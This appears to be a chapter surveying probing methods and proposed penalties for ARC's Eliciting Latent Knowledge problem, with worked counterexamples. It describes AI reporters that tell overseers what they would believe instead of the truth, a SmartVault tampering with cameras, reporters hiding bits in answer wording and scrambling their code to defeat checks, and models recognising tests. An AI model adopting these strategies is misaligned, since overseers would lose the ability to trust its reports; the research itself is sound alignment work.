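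Their own results for Basque show why it matters. In theory, BERT's activations must contain at least as much information as fastText vectors, which represent words without context. But the best BERT probe had a loss of 0.36 bits, against 0.29 for fastText, because it didn't have enough data to learn to extract that information.

Simplicity can't be the only criterion either. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) compared BERT with one-hot vectors, which only identify the word. If researchers care only about what the simplest probes can extract, the one-hot vectors do best on part-of-speech tagging, because a word's identity usually determines its tag. Looking up each word's tag in the training data gives 86% accuracy in English.

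They therefore train many probes and plot accuracy against complexity. They keep the probes that no other probe beats on both accuracy and simplicity, which form a curve called the Pareto frontier. In one version, the complexity penalty is λ times the sum of the singular values of a linear probe's weight matrix, a measure related to how many independent directions the probe reads. They vary λ and report the whole curve, without deciding how much accuracy to trade for simplicity. Another version measures complexity by how well the probe can memorise shuffled labels.

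Which representation looks better then depends on the task. On part-of-speech tagging in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, fastText and one-hot vectors were more accurate than BERT at every level of complexity, as measured by singular values. On full dependency parsing in English, which requires predicting the grammatical structure of the whole sentence, BERT scored 0.57 and fastText 0.40 for area under the curve, with complexity measured by memorisation. These curves compare representations under a stated budget, but they don't establish that the network's later layers use what the probe can extract.

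### When two properties go together

All of these methods address the worry that the probe computes too much of the answer itself. A very simple probe can still read the wrong property if that property coincides with the right one in the training data and is easier to extract. Control tasks don't detect this. Barez and colleagues take high selectivity to indicate that the network encodes the target property, but a probe that relies on a correlated property would also be selective, since neither property helps with random labels. A short code doesn't rule it out either, because an easily read substitute also makes the labels quick to learn.

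In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, for example, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to separate true statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" from false ones. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of this form. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they nearly always scored false statements above true ones. A probe that detects whether the city and country belong together would behave this way. Like the human simulator, it would fit every training label but give the wrong answer wherever that property differed from truth.

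In the middle layers, the same kind of probe also worked on negated statements. That test gave a reason to prefer the probes from later layers. A capacity penalty would not have, because the probes were equally simple at every layer.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, looked for the same problem in an image classifier. For each of 148 concepts, they trained a linear probe on 50 images with the concept and 50 without. They then trained a new probe using 50 of the original probe's false positives as its positive examples. The new probes were trained without any images of the concept, but they identified it with 74% accuracy on average, against 81% for the originals. Some overlap is expected, since the new probe's positive examples were selected using the original probe, and false positives may well resemble the concept. Even so, 81% accuracy is weak evidence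 that a probe has found the concept if a probe trained without examples of it reaches 74%.

### Directions that depend on the prompt

The wording of the prompts can matter as much as the choice of examples. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines attempts to measure whether language models represent that they are being tested. The usual method averages a model's activations over prompts that announce a test and subtracts the average over prompts that look like ordinary use. Researchers score the resulting direction by how well it separates other test prompts from ordinary ones. Two earlier studies had disagreed about whether this score rises or falls with model size.

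Noël wrote six ways to announce a test and six ways to suggest ordinary use, and placed all 36 combinations around identical task text. He compared the resulting directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine was 0.9995 between directions built from the same wordings but different tasks, and 0.37 between directions built from different wordings. On four models from the Qwen2.5 family, keeping the test wording fixed and changing only the ordinary-use wording moved the correlation between score and model size from +0.94 to −0.82. Four models are very few for a correlation, but in two other families the correlation was also positive for some wordings and negative for others.

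Noël then adapted Hewitt and Liang's control by randomly swapping which prompt in each pair was labeled the test. The resulting directions carried no information about testing, but they still reached 70% to 116% of the scores one of the earlier studies published for four models. One likely reason is that the prompts used for scoring differ in obvious ways. A classifier that only counted words could separate them with an AUROC of 0.993.

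A difference of two averages has no hidden layers and no weights to train, so it has hardly any capacity to penalise. Noël recommends using many wordings and reporting the score for each. He estimates that ranking models reliably would take about nine wordings, if the models really differ as much as the published scores imply. The cosine of 0.37 is compatible with all the wordings having something in common, but that could be a property of test prompts in general and not the model's recognition of a test.

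## Penalising the size and running time of a question-answering reporter

A reporter has to answer ordinary questions about a whole situation, so it is much larger than a probe for one property, which may need only a single direction. The reporter's size and running time depend on how it works out its answers. The human simulator and the direct translator give the same answers to the training questions but compute them differently. Christiano and colleagues looked for penalties that would exploit this difference, beginning with penalties on size and running time.

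### Why the translator might be smaller

To answer as a person would, the simulator must contain the person's model of the world and procedure for drawing conclusions from it, as well as a way to extract the footage from the predictor's activations. The translator needs only a rule for finding each human concept in those activations. It doesn't have to encode how the concepts are related, for example that diamonds stay put unless somebody moves them, because the predictor's own computation already reflects this. The translator should therefore be shorter, and a penalty on size should select it.

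The simplest penalty adds the sum of the reporter's squared parameters to its training loss. Stopping training early has a similar effect. Christiano and colleagues leave the details open because they think one counterexample defeats nearly all such penalties. They do expect ordinary regularisation to remove absurd reporters, such as one that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana".

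They also consider training a separate reporter for a single question, such as whether the diamond is in the room. This makes the translator smaller, since it has fewer concepts to find. The simulator stays about the same size, because a person may draw on any part of their model of the world to answer even one question. If the narrow reporter proved trustworthy, its answers could help train a general one.

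### When the translator is larger

The simulator's size depends on the human model, whereas the translator's depends on how much the predictor's concepts differ from human ones. For example, to answer how many people are in a room, the translator needs rules for recognising people among solid bodies if the predictor represents those. If the predictor represents molecules, atoms or fields instead, the translator also needs rules for identifying bodies from them. The simulator needs none of these rules because it uses only the footage and the actions.

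Suppose the simulator takes 1,000,000 bits to write down, and the translator takes 1,000 bits for each of the predictor's variables that it consults.

| Variables consulted | Translator | Simulator | Lower penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | Translator |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | Neither |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | Simulator |

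The penalty selects the simulator when there are more than 1,000 variables. Adjusting the weight λ doesn't help, because the two reporters fit the training labels equally well. A reporter for a single question might use fewer variables, but with a large enough predictor it would also need more than 1,000.

Christiano and colleagues give a more exact example using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch between live and dead according to three fixed rules. The predictor represents the history of every cell. People in this world see only the total number of live cells in each large block of the grid, and they explain the changing totals by imagining objects, such as a type that has size 5 and moves diagonally.

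To say whether such an object is at a given place, the translator needs a table giving the exact pattern of cells for each type of object. The simulator needs only the rules people use for how objects move, collide and decay. If the objects consist of more and more cells, the table grows in proportion, while Christiano and colleagues assume that the human rules grow more slowly. For large enough objects, the translator could then be the more complex of the two. (Regular patterns would allow a shorter table, so the argument needs patterns without much regularity.)

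The simulator may also be smaller than this comparison suggests. A predictor trained on footage of people probably already has a good model of human behaviour, which a reporter could use instead of containing its own. If this reduced the simulator to 50,000 bits, the simulator would have the lower penalty whenever the translator needed more than 50 variables. Christiano and colleagues set this possibility aside because a reporter that models humans on its own seems the harder problem. Preventing a reporter from using the predictor's model of people wouldn't stop it from learning its own.

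### Penalising the time each answer takes

A short rule can take a long time to apply. The translator that searches a billion positions for the diamond follows a rule that fits in a sentence, so a size penalty would favour it. But if the translator needs one step per position and the simulator needs ten million steps in total, the translator takes a hundred times as long, and a penalty on running time would favour the simulator.

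The hope behind a running-time penalty is that the simulator will usually be slower than the translator. To answer even a single question, the simulator has to work out what a person would conclude from the footage, which may mean considering many explanations. The predictor has already worked out what is happening in order to forecast the footage, and the translator can reuse the result. As predictors become larger and do more of this work, the translator may save more time by reusing their results.

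Christiano and colleagues describe a kind of training data that could make this saving large. A trusted person operates the SmartVault, tries to fool an onlooker, and then labels what really happened. Suppose someone could tamper with the camera through any of a hundred software flaws, and the operator uses the ninth. An onlooker who thinks only of other flaws will miss the tampering. A reporter that simulates this onlooker will get the label wrong, but one that simulates a more patient onlooker who checks every flaw will get it right.

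If checking each of the hundred flaws takes a million steps, the patient simulator needs 100 million. If the translator needs 20 million steps to find the predictor's conclusion and put it in human terms, it is five times as fast. A simulator limited to 20 million steps could check only 20 flaws, so it would make mistakes and have a higher fit error.

The counterexample is a training set whose questions don't require this much work. If five checks are enough to get every label right, the simulator needs only 5 million steps and has the lower penalty. A larger predictor increases the simulator's advantage if the translator then has to look through more variables, because the simulator still needs only 5 million steps.

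Inferences that are too hard for any simulator, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form, don't necessarily help the translator, because the predictor may be unable to make them either. Useful training questions are ones that the predictor has already solved and that a simulation of human reasoning can solve only slowly. Even on these, the translator has to save more time than any change to the simulator would, such as adding a few good shortcuts.

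Christiano and colleagues nevertheless think that this counterexample leaves much more hope than the others they consider. Designers of the training set can't limit how large the translator must be, but they have some control over how hard the questions are. Nobody has shown that a set of questions with the required property is impossible, and checking that answers are consistent with each other might make a simulator's task harder still.

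They would also accept a weaker result, in which the best reporter under the penalty uses direct translation as one step but combines it with shortcuts that sometimes produce false answers. They think finding any training task whose best solution includes direct translation would deal with the hardest part of the problem. People would still have to separate the translation from the shortcuts.

### What a preference for speed costs

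*Musings on the Speed Prior* is a sceptical reply to this hope. A speed prior ranks fast programs above slow ones before any data come in. The essay's main objection is that a strong enough preference for speed selects a lookup table, which stores every training answer and retrieves it when a question repeats, but is no use for new questions. Adding a penalty on size rules out the table, but the translator may then be rejected too because it is too large.

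Suppose the penalty is the number of bits plus *r* times the number of steps, and three reporters fit the training labels perfectly.

| Reporter | Size in bits | Steps per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 1 million | 100 million |
| Direct translator | 1 billion | 20 million |
| Lookup table | 100 billion | 1,000 |

The translator has the lowest total only if *r* is between about 12.5 and about 4,950. Below that range the simulator has the lowest total, and above it the lookup table does. If the translator took more than 100 million steps, it would be both larger and slower than the simulator, so it wouldn't have the lowest total at any value of *r*. The people who choose *r* don't know the figures in the table, and they can't recognise the right value from the training loss, which is the same for all three reporters.

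*Musings on the Speed Prior* also considers measuring circuit size, which avoids choosing *r*. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates, and the number of gates limits both the amount of computation and the length of the circuit's description. This measure fixes the balance between size and speed, but the essay finds no particular reason why that balance should favour the translator, and no strong reason why it shouldn't.

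Another objection is that penalising running time can favour a program that fails in new situations. A program might learn to predict how balls bounce around in a box from examples in which each ball hits only its neighbours. The shortest program has one rule for collisions between any two balls. A faster program checks only for collisions between neighbours, so it fails once the balls mix. More varied examples would correct this, but the owner of the SmartVault can't reliably label the situations that matter most.

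A comment on the essay argues that the problem with lookup tables is less general than the essay suggests. If speed means circuit depth, the number of gates a signal passes through in succession, then finding an entry in a table of *n* items takes a depth of about log *n*. Testing whether a binary number is odd requires only its last digit, so for that task the rule is faster than the table. The reply is that realistic tasks rarely have such shallow solutions. Despite its objections, the essay concludes that a stronger preference for speed would probably improve safety, though it might reduce performance.

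### How complex translation has to be

Both counterexamples depend on the translator growing with the predictor. Christiano later suggested that this growth might be limited. He informally defined a predictor as knowing something if it achieves a lower loss by behaving differently depending on that information. Such a predictor must already contain the computation that makes the information useful. A translator might need little more complexity than this part of the predictor, plus an amount that depends on the human model.

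The translator could still become arbitrarily large in absolute terms. Christiano gives the example of a reporter with 0.1% of the predictor's complexity, however large the predictor gets. Training the two together would then be only slightly harder than training the predictor alone. But this wouldn't make a size penalty select the translator, because the translator would also have to be smaller than the simulator. If the predictor takes a trillion bits, 0.1% of it is a billion bits, which is a thousand times the size of the simulator in the first table.

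The limit is also open to dispute because people ask about things the predictor never computes. A predictor might represent the position of the diamond and the boundaries of the vault without working out whether the diamond is inside the vault. Most people would say it knows the answer, and the missing step is short. Other questions could require any amount of further calculation, and someone could always ask more of them. If the translator has to answer them all, the size of the predictor doesn't limit the translator's complexity.

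One proposed way to draw the line adds the length *K* of a program that extracts the answer to the logarithm of its running time *T*, and counts the answer as known only if

$$K + \log_2 T < L$$

for some chosen limit *L*. A program of length 6 that runs for 8 steps gives 6 + 3 = 9, so the answer counts as known for any limit above 9. The program has to be right in every situation, since otherwise a program that always says "yes" would count as knowledge whenever the answer happened to be yes. This definition excludes the contents of an encrypted book that would take centuries to decipher, even though the predictor has every letter of the ciphertext.

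A limit of this kind applies to one question at a time. With a fixed list of questions, one could break each into simpler ones until each can be answered directly from the predictor's activations, then add up the lengths of all the steps to get an upper limit on the translator's size. For the SmartVault, a short list might be enough. But an upper limit on the translator's size doesn't show that the translator is smaller than the simulator.

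The simulator may grow as well. The people who label the training data could use AI assistants to learn more about the world, and a larger computing budget would allow more assistance. Christiano and colleagues therefore often have in mind a simulator that reproduces the best understanding people could reach with such help. That understanding is harder to simulate than an unaided person's. If the translator in the first example consults 10,000 variables, it takes 10 million bits, so the size penalty would select it only if assistance made the simulator more than ten times as large.

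Christiano accepts that this argument applies to size as well as running time, but thinks it helps more with running time. There may be a limit to how much complexity people can add to their understanding, even with assistants. The assistants might also share most of their parameters with the predictor, in which case a simulator could reuse what they contribute. Supplying many hard inference problems seems easier. And if training needs only a modest number of high-quality labels, people can use far more computation on each label than the reporter could feasibly use on its answer.

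### Worst cases and trained networks

ARC requires a penalty to work for every predictor, so a counterexample has to be coherent but doesn't have to be likely. Christiano and colleagues say their example of ever lower levels of physics isn't particularly realistic and couldn't continue indefinitely, because the physical world has finite complexity. But they find it plausible that translation is already quite complex for existing networks, given how complicated the networks' internals look.

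The counterexample doesn't settle whether the penalty would fail in practice, which depends on where real networks fall in the first table. If a single neuron represented whether the diamond is in the room, the translator would be tiny, and training with a preference for simple or sparse reporters might find it. But the network might have another neuron for whether a person would think the diamond is in the room. A simulator could then read that neuron and be just as small as the translator.

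Real networks are also much less tidy than the Bayes nets in the argument, which could change the point at which a penalty fails. Christiano and colleagues give a deliberately caricatured example in which a method that works for Bayes nets with fewer than a billion parameters might keep working for a real network with up to a trillion, because most of the network's parameters wouldn't belong to a single unified model of the world. They don't expect the untidiness to make an honest reporter easier to train in general.

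Even if the translator is the smallest or fastest reporter that fits, gradient descent may not find it. Training adjusts random starting parameters step by step, without comparing all the programs a network could express. A comment on *Musings on the Speed Prior* suggests that a solution's probability under the distribution of starting parameters matters most. In some theoretical models of extremely wide networks, training hardly changes the internal features, so a short or fast solution that is improbable at the start has almost no influence on the output.

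The essay also cites double descent, a pattern seen in ordinary training. As researchers enlarge a network, its performance on new examples often improves, then gets worse until around the size at which the network first fits all the training data, and then improves again. The smallest network that fits the data is therefore near the worst point. *Musings on the Speed Prior* treats this as evidence against penalising total computation, but not against penalising depth, since networks with very different ratios of width to depth can perform about equally well. The same commenter objects that double descent experiments usually vary width, which hardly affects speed if one measures it by depth.

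In practice, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different penalties, including several balances between size and speed, and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reported tampering. They reason that a reporter that does well in training and then fails is most likely to fail by saying what a person would believe, so even a lone report of tampering that no person would have noticed deserves attention. This reasoning would fail if training rewarded some reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with the rest. The method also requires at least one reporter to detect the tampering, which the penalties make more likely only if some of them favour translation on the network in question.

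## Penalising which parts of the model a reporter uses

A penalty on size or running time applies only to the reporter's own program, not to where in the predictor it gets its information, which is the clearest difference between the two reporters. The human simulator works from the actions and the footage, including the forecast, while the direct translator reads variables that the predictor computes while making its forecast. Christiano and colleagues proposed penalties based on this difference, and entrants in a later competition added more. For each penalty, ARC has described a case in which training could still select a reporter that gives the answers people would believe.

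### Charging for the predictor's computation

The predictor computes its forecast last. A reporter needs the whole forecast to work out what a person will conclude from the footage, but it may be able to work out what happened to the diamond from a much earlier stage of the computation. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest penalising the reporter for all the computation behind the activations it reads. They also penalise the reporter's own computation, since it could otherwise read only the predictor's inputs and repeat the rest of the work without penalty. One way to apply both penalties is to give the reporter only those inputs and the random numbers the predictor used. It then has to recompute any later variable it needs, so its running time includes both amounts of computation.

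Suppose that 20 minutes into an hour-long forecast, a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen rips near the end. The predictor works through the hour in order, using 1 million steps per minute. A translator that needs 5 million steps of its own can answer once the predictor has reached the theft, for a total of 25 million. The simulator's answer depends on whether the footage ever reveals the theft, so the predictor must run through the whole hour. Even if the simulator itself takes only 2 million steps, the total is 62 million.

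The penalty fails when a reporter can work out what people will believe before it can work out what is true. Suppose a robber tampers with the camera at minute 5 so that it will keep showing a diamond whatever happens. At minute 20 he decides whether to steal the diamond, and he will do so only if nobody can find out. At minute 5 it is unclear whether he will take it, but already clear that nobody watching will think he has. A reporter could answer "yes" as soon as it finds evidence either that the diamond will be in the room or that people will believe it is. If the search takes 3 million steps, this reporter's total is 8 million, against 25 million for the translator, and its answer is wrong whenever the robber steals the diamond.

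The shortcut does no harm in training, where people's beliefs are correct, and it saves time whenever the belief becomes predictable first. Christiano and colleagues conclude that training could select the shortcut if it ever helps on the training set. They add that the SmartVault might itself tamper in this way, because doing so leads the reporter to say that the diamond is safe.

This reporter does contain a direct translator, since one of the two things it looks for is evidence about the diamond itself. If the designers knew the shortcut, they could train a translator to do well in combination with it, then remove the shortcut and use the translator alone. But they usually won't know which shortcuts a predictor allows. Christiano and colleagues hoped that people with AI assistance could learn the translator and the shortcuts as separate pieces. This depends on improving the penalties until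 a typical bad reporter contains a direct translator, which they thought plausible but less than 50% likely.

### Limiting how many activations the reporter reads

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new ideas. It received 197 proposals, awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and gave 24 other proposals honourable mentions (*ELK prize results*, 2022). A proposal could win by handling the counterexamples ARC had already listed, so a prize did not mean that ARC thought the proposal would work in every case.

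Several winners proposed penalising a reporter for reading too many of the predictor's activations. Another version trains a separate model to reconstruct the footage from the activations the reporter reads, and penalises the reporter if the reconstruction succeeds. Both penalties are meant to favour the translator, on the hope that it needs only a few activations about the diamond while the simulator needs the footage.

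If the reporter can choose different activations in each situation, the penalty fails again in the case of the robber who tampers first. A few activations about the camera may be enough to predict what people will believe, while predicting whether he takes the diamond requires more.

The designers could instead fix a small set of activations that the reporter may use for each question. This might work if the predictor kept each fact in a known place. For example, a simulation of a room might keep everything about one corner in the same group of variables. But a predictor might keep a list of sentences in some internal language, adding each fact as it comes up. The sentence about the diamond could be twelfth in the list one night and four-thousandth the next, so a translator restricted to fixed positions would usually miss it.

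A third approach gives each of many reporters a random selection of activations, in the hope that some selections allow translation but not simulation. Suppose each activation is kept with probability *p*, the translator needs *n* of them, and the simulator needs *m* others. The chance that a selection allows only translation is

$$p^n\,(1-p^m)$$

If *n* is 1,000,000 and *m* is 1,000, this chance is at most about 0.00037, or one selection in 2,700, whatever the value of *p*. If the translator needs ten times as many activations, the chance is about ten times smaller. The Alignment Research Center considered cleverer ways of selecting activations, such as keeping or dropping them in groups, and thought these might work better in practice but would still face the same kind of counterexample.

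### Penalising reporters that work with many predictors

A direct translator depends on the details of one predictor. To find out whether there is a diamond in the room, it might test whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would give nonsense on a predictor that used those variables for something else. The simulator only needs to find the actions and the footage, so it would give plausible answers with many different predictors. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest a penalty that grows with the number of predictors a reporter works with, to reward what they call "specificity".

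Nobody can count all those predictors, so the proposed algorithm searches for a simpler one that would do as well. Let *L*(θ) be the size of a predictor with parameters θ, plus a measure of how implausible people find the reporter's answers about the footage that predictor generates. The penalty is

$$\text{size of reporter} + L(\theta_{\text{actual}}) - \min_{\theta} L(\theta)$$

The difference between the last two terms is roughly the part of the actual predictor's complexity that the reporter doesn't account for. It is large for a simulator, because a much simpler predictor could generate footage about which the simulator gives plausible answers. It should be small for a translator, which works only with predictors that resemble the actual one. (A predictor that was certain nothing ever happens would be simple and would go with almost any reporter, so people also have to check whether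 it gives events reasonable probabilities.)

A simulator can do well on this measure if it is modified to store a description of the expected predictor and compare one random part of that description with the actual predictor before each answer. If they differ, the reporter answers with nonsense. Otherwise it answers as a person would. It therefore works with exactly one predictor. The check takes little time, but the reporter has to be large enough to hold the description.

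The table gives invented sizes, in millions of bits, for a predictor that takes 10,000 million.

| Reporter | Own size | Unexplained part of predictor | Total | Total if the predictor takes only 1 million bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | At least 1,000 |
| Human simulator | 1 | 9,000 | 9,001 | At most 2 |
| Simulator that checks the predictor | 10,001 | 0 | 10,001 | 2 |

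With the complex predictor, the translator has the lowest total even though it is a thousand times as large as the simulator. Christiano and colleagues see significant promise in cases like this, where the reporter is much simpler than the predictor, and they think such cases may be typical. With the simple predictor, the penalty has little effect because the unexplained part can't be larger than the whole predictor.

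A predictor can have a short description even when translating from it takes a long one, as the Game of Life shows. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are, and every other cell is dead at the next step. A table covering every combination of a cell and its neighbours has 512 entries, so 512 bits are enough to state the rules. But a predictor that simulates the game has a variable for each cell at each step, or a billion variables for a block of 1,000 by 1,000 cells over 1,000 steps. Its description stays short because the same rules apply to every cell at every step.

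The translator's table of object patterns has no such shortcut. If each pattern has a million cells with no regularity, one type of object takes about a million bits to describe, nearly two thousand times the length of the rules. Answering a question is also slow, because the translator has to compare every cell of the pattern with the predicted grid. Christiano and colleagues assume that human reasoning slows much more gradually as the objects grow.

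They acknowledge that a good predictor also needs to know which starting arrangements of cells are likely. If the world contains people, this includes everything the predictor knows about human psychology, so its description would be long after all. They doubt that this rescues the penalty, because both reporters account equally well for the part of the predictor that describes people. The simulator is still smaller, so the other reporter would have to account for the rest of the predictor enough better to offset its larger size. But they say that the question isn't completely settled.

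Shortening the translator too might fix this. It might contain only a few facts about diamonds, such as that they are rare, hard and sparkly, and then search the predictor for whatever fits them. But it is hard to state the facts so that "whatever a person would call a diamond" doesn't also fit.

Two entrants in the competition proposed penalising any reporter that is easy to change into one that works with many predictors. This was meant to rule out the simulator that checks the predictor, since removing the check would be such a change. The counterexample is a reporter whose code is so scrambled that finding and removing the check is as hard as building a new simulator.

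### The cost of adapting a simulator

Many of these counterexamples follow a pattern. Let *T* be the cost of the translator under the ordinary penalties on size and time, *S* the cost of the simulator, and *A* the extra cost of adapting the simulator to pass some new test. If the translator and the adapted simulator do equally well on the test, training prefers the adapted simulator whenever

$$S + A < T$$

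The counterexamples to size and time penalties describe predictors for which *T* can grow without limit while *S* stays the same. A new test can help with those predictors only if *A* grows along with *T*. For the specificity penalty, *A* is roughly the length of the predictor's description. In the Game of Life, this length stays nearly constant as the objects get larger, while *T* keeps growing.

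### Compressing the predictor's state

Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, as well as an entrant known only as "P", won prizes for proposing to limit what the reporter can learn about the footage. One version trains a compressor to turn the predictor's activations into a summary. The summary must contain enough information to answer a large set of questions, but not enough for another model to reconstruct the footage. A reporter that sees only the summary would lack the details it needs to work out what a person would believe.

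But the compressor sees all the activations, so it could simulate a person itself. It could work out how likely a person would think each possible set of answers, then encode the simulated person's answers, using shorter codes for likelier sets. The summary would contain only those answers, including the person's mistakes. It could also be shorter than any summary useful for translation, because it drops everything in the predictor's state that has no meaning in human terms.

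The Alignment Research Center (ARC) was unsure whether any compressor could do this in a reasonable time. The obvious method is to consider every possible world, but even 100 yes-or-no questions have about 10³⁰ possible sets of answers. In some settings there are approximations that take little compute, but assuming one is available makes the counterexample more speculative. In practice, ARC expected the best compressor to use something like direct translation for some questions and something more like human simulation for others.

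### Continuity

Sam Marks won a prize for proposing a penalty on abrupt changes in the reporter's answers. Suppose a robber commits a series of thefts, raising a fake screen in front of the camera each time. The first screen takes 1 second to raise, and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so the ninth takes about 4 milliseconds and the tenth about 2. Suppose also that the ninth just shows up in a frame of the video, while the tenth goes up entirely between frames. The two thefts are almost the same, so the translator gives almost the same answer for both. But the simulator switches from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is safe", because a person watching would notice only the ninth screen.

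The designers could use this difference by finding pairs of situations in which the predictor's activations are close together and penalising the reporter if its answers are far apart. They could restrict the test to questions whose answers should change gradually, such as where an object is.

Penalising reporters whose answers change abruptly can count against a correct translator. If the predictor stores information as sentences, adding "not" changes its activations very little but reverses the meaning, so the translator has to change its answer abruptly. A simulator may change its answers less. Training the predictor to represent the world more smoothly might not help, since the world can change abruptly too. A tiny difference in a ball's momentum can determine which side of an obstacle it passes, and so where it is a few seconds later. In 2022, ARC knew of no definition of continuity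 under which the translator would reliably do better.

### Sensitivity and usefulness to a second model

If the footage from two nights is identical but a thief took the diamond on only one of them, a simulator gives the same answers for both nights, while a translator gives different answers. Some entrants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, or change more when the predictor's activations change.

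A simulator can meet this test by using some of the activations as a source of random numbers. Suppose a person watching the footage would be 90% sure that the diamond is safe. The reporter answers "yes" for nine-tenths of the random numbers and "no" for the rest, regardless of what happened to the diamond. In training, where people are nearly certain, this rarely changes an answer, so it barely hurts the simulator's training performance. The proposals received only honourable mentions.

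A stronger version requires the variation to be useful. Sixteen of the named prize winners or teams proposed ways of training a second model that relies on the reporter's answers, most often to guess the predictor's activations, and rewarding the reporter when the second model succeeds. Random-looking answers would help less here, especially if the second model had too little computing power to recover the activations from them.

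The reporter could still pass information in the wording of its answers. If it can phrase "yes" in eight ways that mean the same thing, each answer can carry three extra bits, and a hundred answers can carry 300. It could also pass information through its answers to questions that people can't check. To prevent this, the designers could allow only a few fixed answers and require them to be consistent with each other.

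A more elaborate reporter might produce a made-up but consistent account of the world and hide the information in its details. For example, events on the far side of the moon hardly affect the vault, so a reporter could describe them in any way. Designers could leave out questions unrelated to the diamond, but some freedom would remain. When people can't rule out tampering, the footage leaves many details open, including whether any tampering happened. The Alignment Research Center describes the possibility of encoding information efficiently in this way as a substantial additional pessimistic assumption, so it gave prizes to proposals that only this counterexample defeats.

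Another proposal has the predictor pass part of its work, described in human terms, to a second model that reasons as people do. Accurate descriptions would make the second model more helpful, but so would some false ones. For example, the reporter could describe a fictitious computer in the corner of the vault whose output affects what happens next, and the second model would then do the calculation that computer is supposedly running.

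Other entrants took the opposite approach and penalised reporters that are useful for predicting people. A simulator contains a model of human reasoning, so a second model should be able to reuse it for other predictions about people. As with the hidden check, the counterexample is a simulator with scrambled code. ARC's extreme example is indistinguishability obfuscation, which many people think is possible. It scrambles programs so that, if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody could tell in practice which one a scrambled version came from. But ARC thought simpler scrambling would be enough to defeat these proposals.

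### Interventions defined by the reporter

Abram Demski won a prize for a test that changes the predictor's state instead of only reading it. It has five steps.

1. People put questions to the reporter about some situation.
2. They choose a different answer to one of the questions, for example that the diamond is gone.
3. An algorithm finds the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give this answer.
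4. The predictor recomputes everything that depends on what has changed.
5. The reporter answers further questions about the new state, and people judge whether its answers are plausible.

With a translator, the change should affect the variables that represent the diamond, and the predictor should then compute the consequences, such as an empty pedestal in the footage. A simulator has no such connection to those variables, so its later answers might not fit the change people asked for.

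The smallest change is hard to find if the reporter's answers don't depend on a fixed set of variables, as with the predictor that keeps a list of sentences. A second problem is a reporter that uses the test to receive messages. It monitors one small part of the predictor's state and simulates a person as long as nothing there looks unusual. If that part has changed, the reporter decodes the change as a statement such as "the diamond is gone" and simulates a person who has been told this. Writing a short message takes a much smaller change than altering everything connected with a theft, so the algorithm in step 3 selects the message. The reporter then gives plausible later answers because it works them out itself, much as the unrestricted alignment maps carried out the algorithm they were supposed to find.

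McGrath, who had looked for human concepts in the game-playing program AlphaZero, commented that work on the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) problem often reinvented existing methods, such as sparse probing and interchange interventions. He didn't find much of this work useful, and would have preferred to build the central difficulty into a more tractable research programme. ARC turned to explaining why patterns in a model's behaviour hold. For example, if a predictor treats a diamond that is present now as likely to be present a moment later, something in its parameters should explain this. Such an explanation might show whether an answer follows from the predictor's computation or the reporter made it up. But ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* states that the center didn't yet have an adequate notion of what an explanation is.

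### Changing the reporter in small steps

Several other prize-winning proposals are designed to avoid comparing *S* + *A* with *T*. They involve training a series of predictors, each slightly more complex than the last, with a reporter for each, and penalising only the change from one reporter to the next. For the simplest predictor, a translator may be the reporter with the lowest penalty. After that, updating the translator should require only small changes, whereas switching to a simulator would incur the penalty for the whole simulator at once. The Alignment Research Center notes that many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because small updates are enough to keep it so.

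The counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second way of making predictions. In the Game of Life, it might begin by tracking whole objects, then add a simulation of individual cells and average the two forecasts. Even if the cell simulation counts for only 1% of the average at first, translating from it requires the full table of patterns. If a simulator is smaller than that table, the smallest update is to keep the old translator for the part that tracks objects and add a simulator for the rest. The predictor might develop its own method of converting objects into cells, which a translator could reuse. But ARC thought it easy to imagine a case in which predictions would improve more if the cell simulation were refined until it replaced the old method.

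## Rewarding answers that are consistent with one another

A human simulator treats each situation separately, so its answers about different situations need not fit together. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest asking the reporter about many situations and penalising it if people find the overall pattern of answers implausible. Suppose the actions and footage on two nights are nearly identical, but tampering is obvious on only one. A reporter that describes tampering only on that night is probably describing what a person could notice.

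### A suspicious correlation

In a more precise example, a robber takes the diamond unless the SmartVault stops him. Some action sequences include a harmless-looking step, X, such as accessing one memory location repeatedly. The predictor has learned that X helps corrupt the camera. When X occurs, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to the diamond actually being safe. People can see X but don't know what it does, so they put both chances at 1%.

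When X occurs, the forecast shows a safe diamond about half the time. A person who sees this footage thinks that tampering and a successful defence are equally likely explanations, and that both together are very unlikely. Over many situations with X, the two reporters give these answers:

| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | Under 1% | About 0.5% |
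| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | Under 1% | About 6% |

The simulator's answers make tampering and safety look like alternatives, although they are independent in the predictor's model. Penalising such correlations would therefore favour the translator. To avoid the penalty, a simulator would have to compare its answers with those it would give in other situations, without information about which ones people will check. Christiano and colleagues hoped that translating would then take less computation than simulating.

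Their counterexample is a reporter that makes its answers look consistent. It starts with the simulator's answers, searches for correlations that would reveal what it is doing, and adjusts its answers to cancel them. They suspect that some such strategy always exists, since otherwise consistency checks alone would determine the truth. Usually several coherent explanations fit the same observations, and people choose between them on other grounds, such as simplicity.

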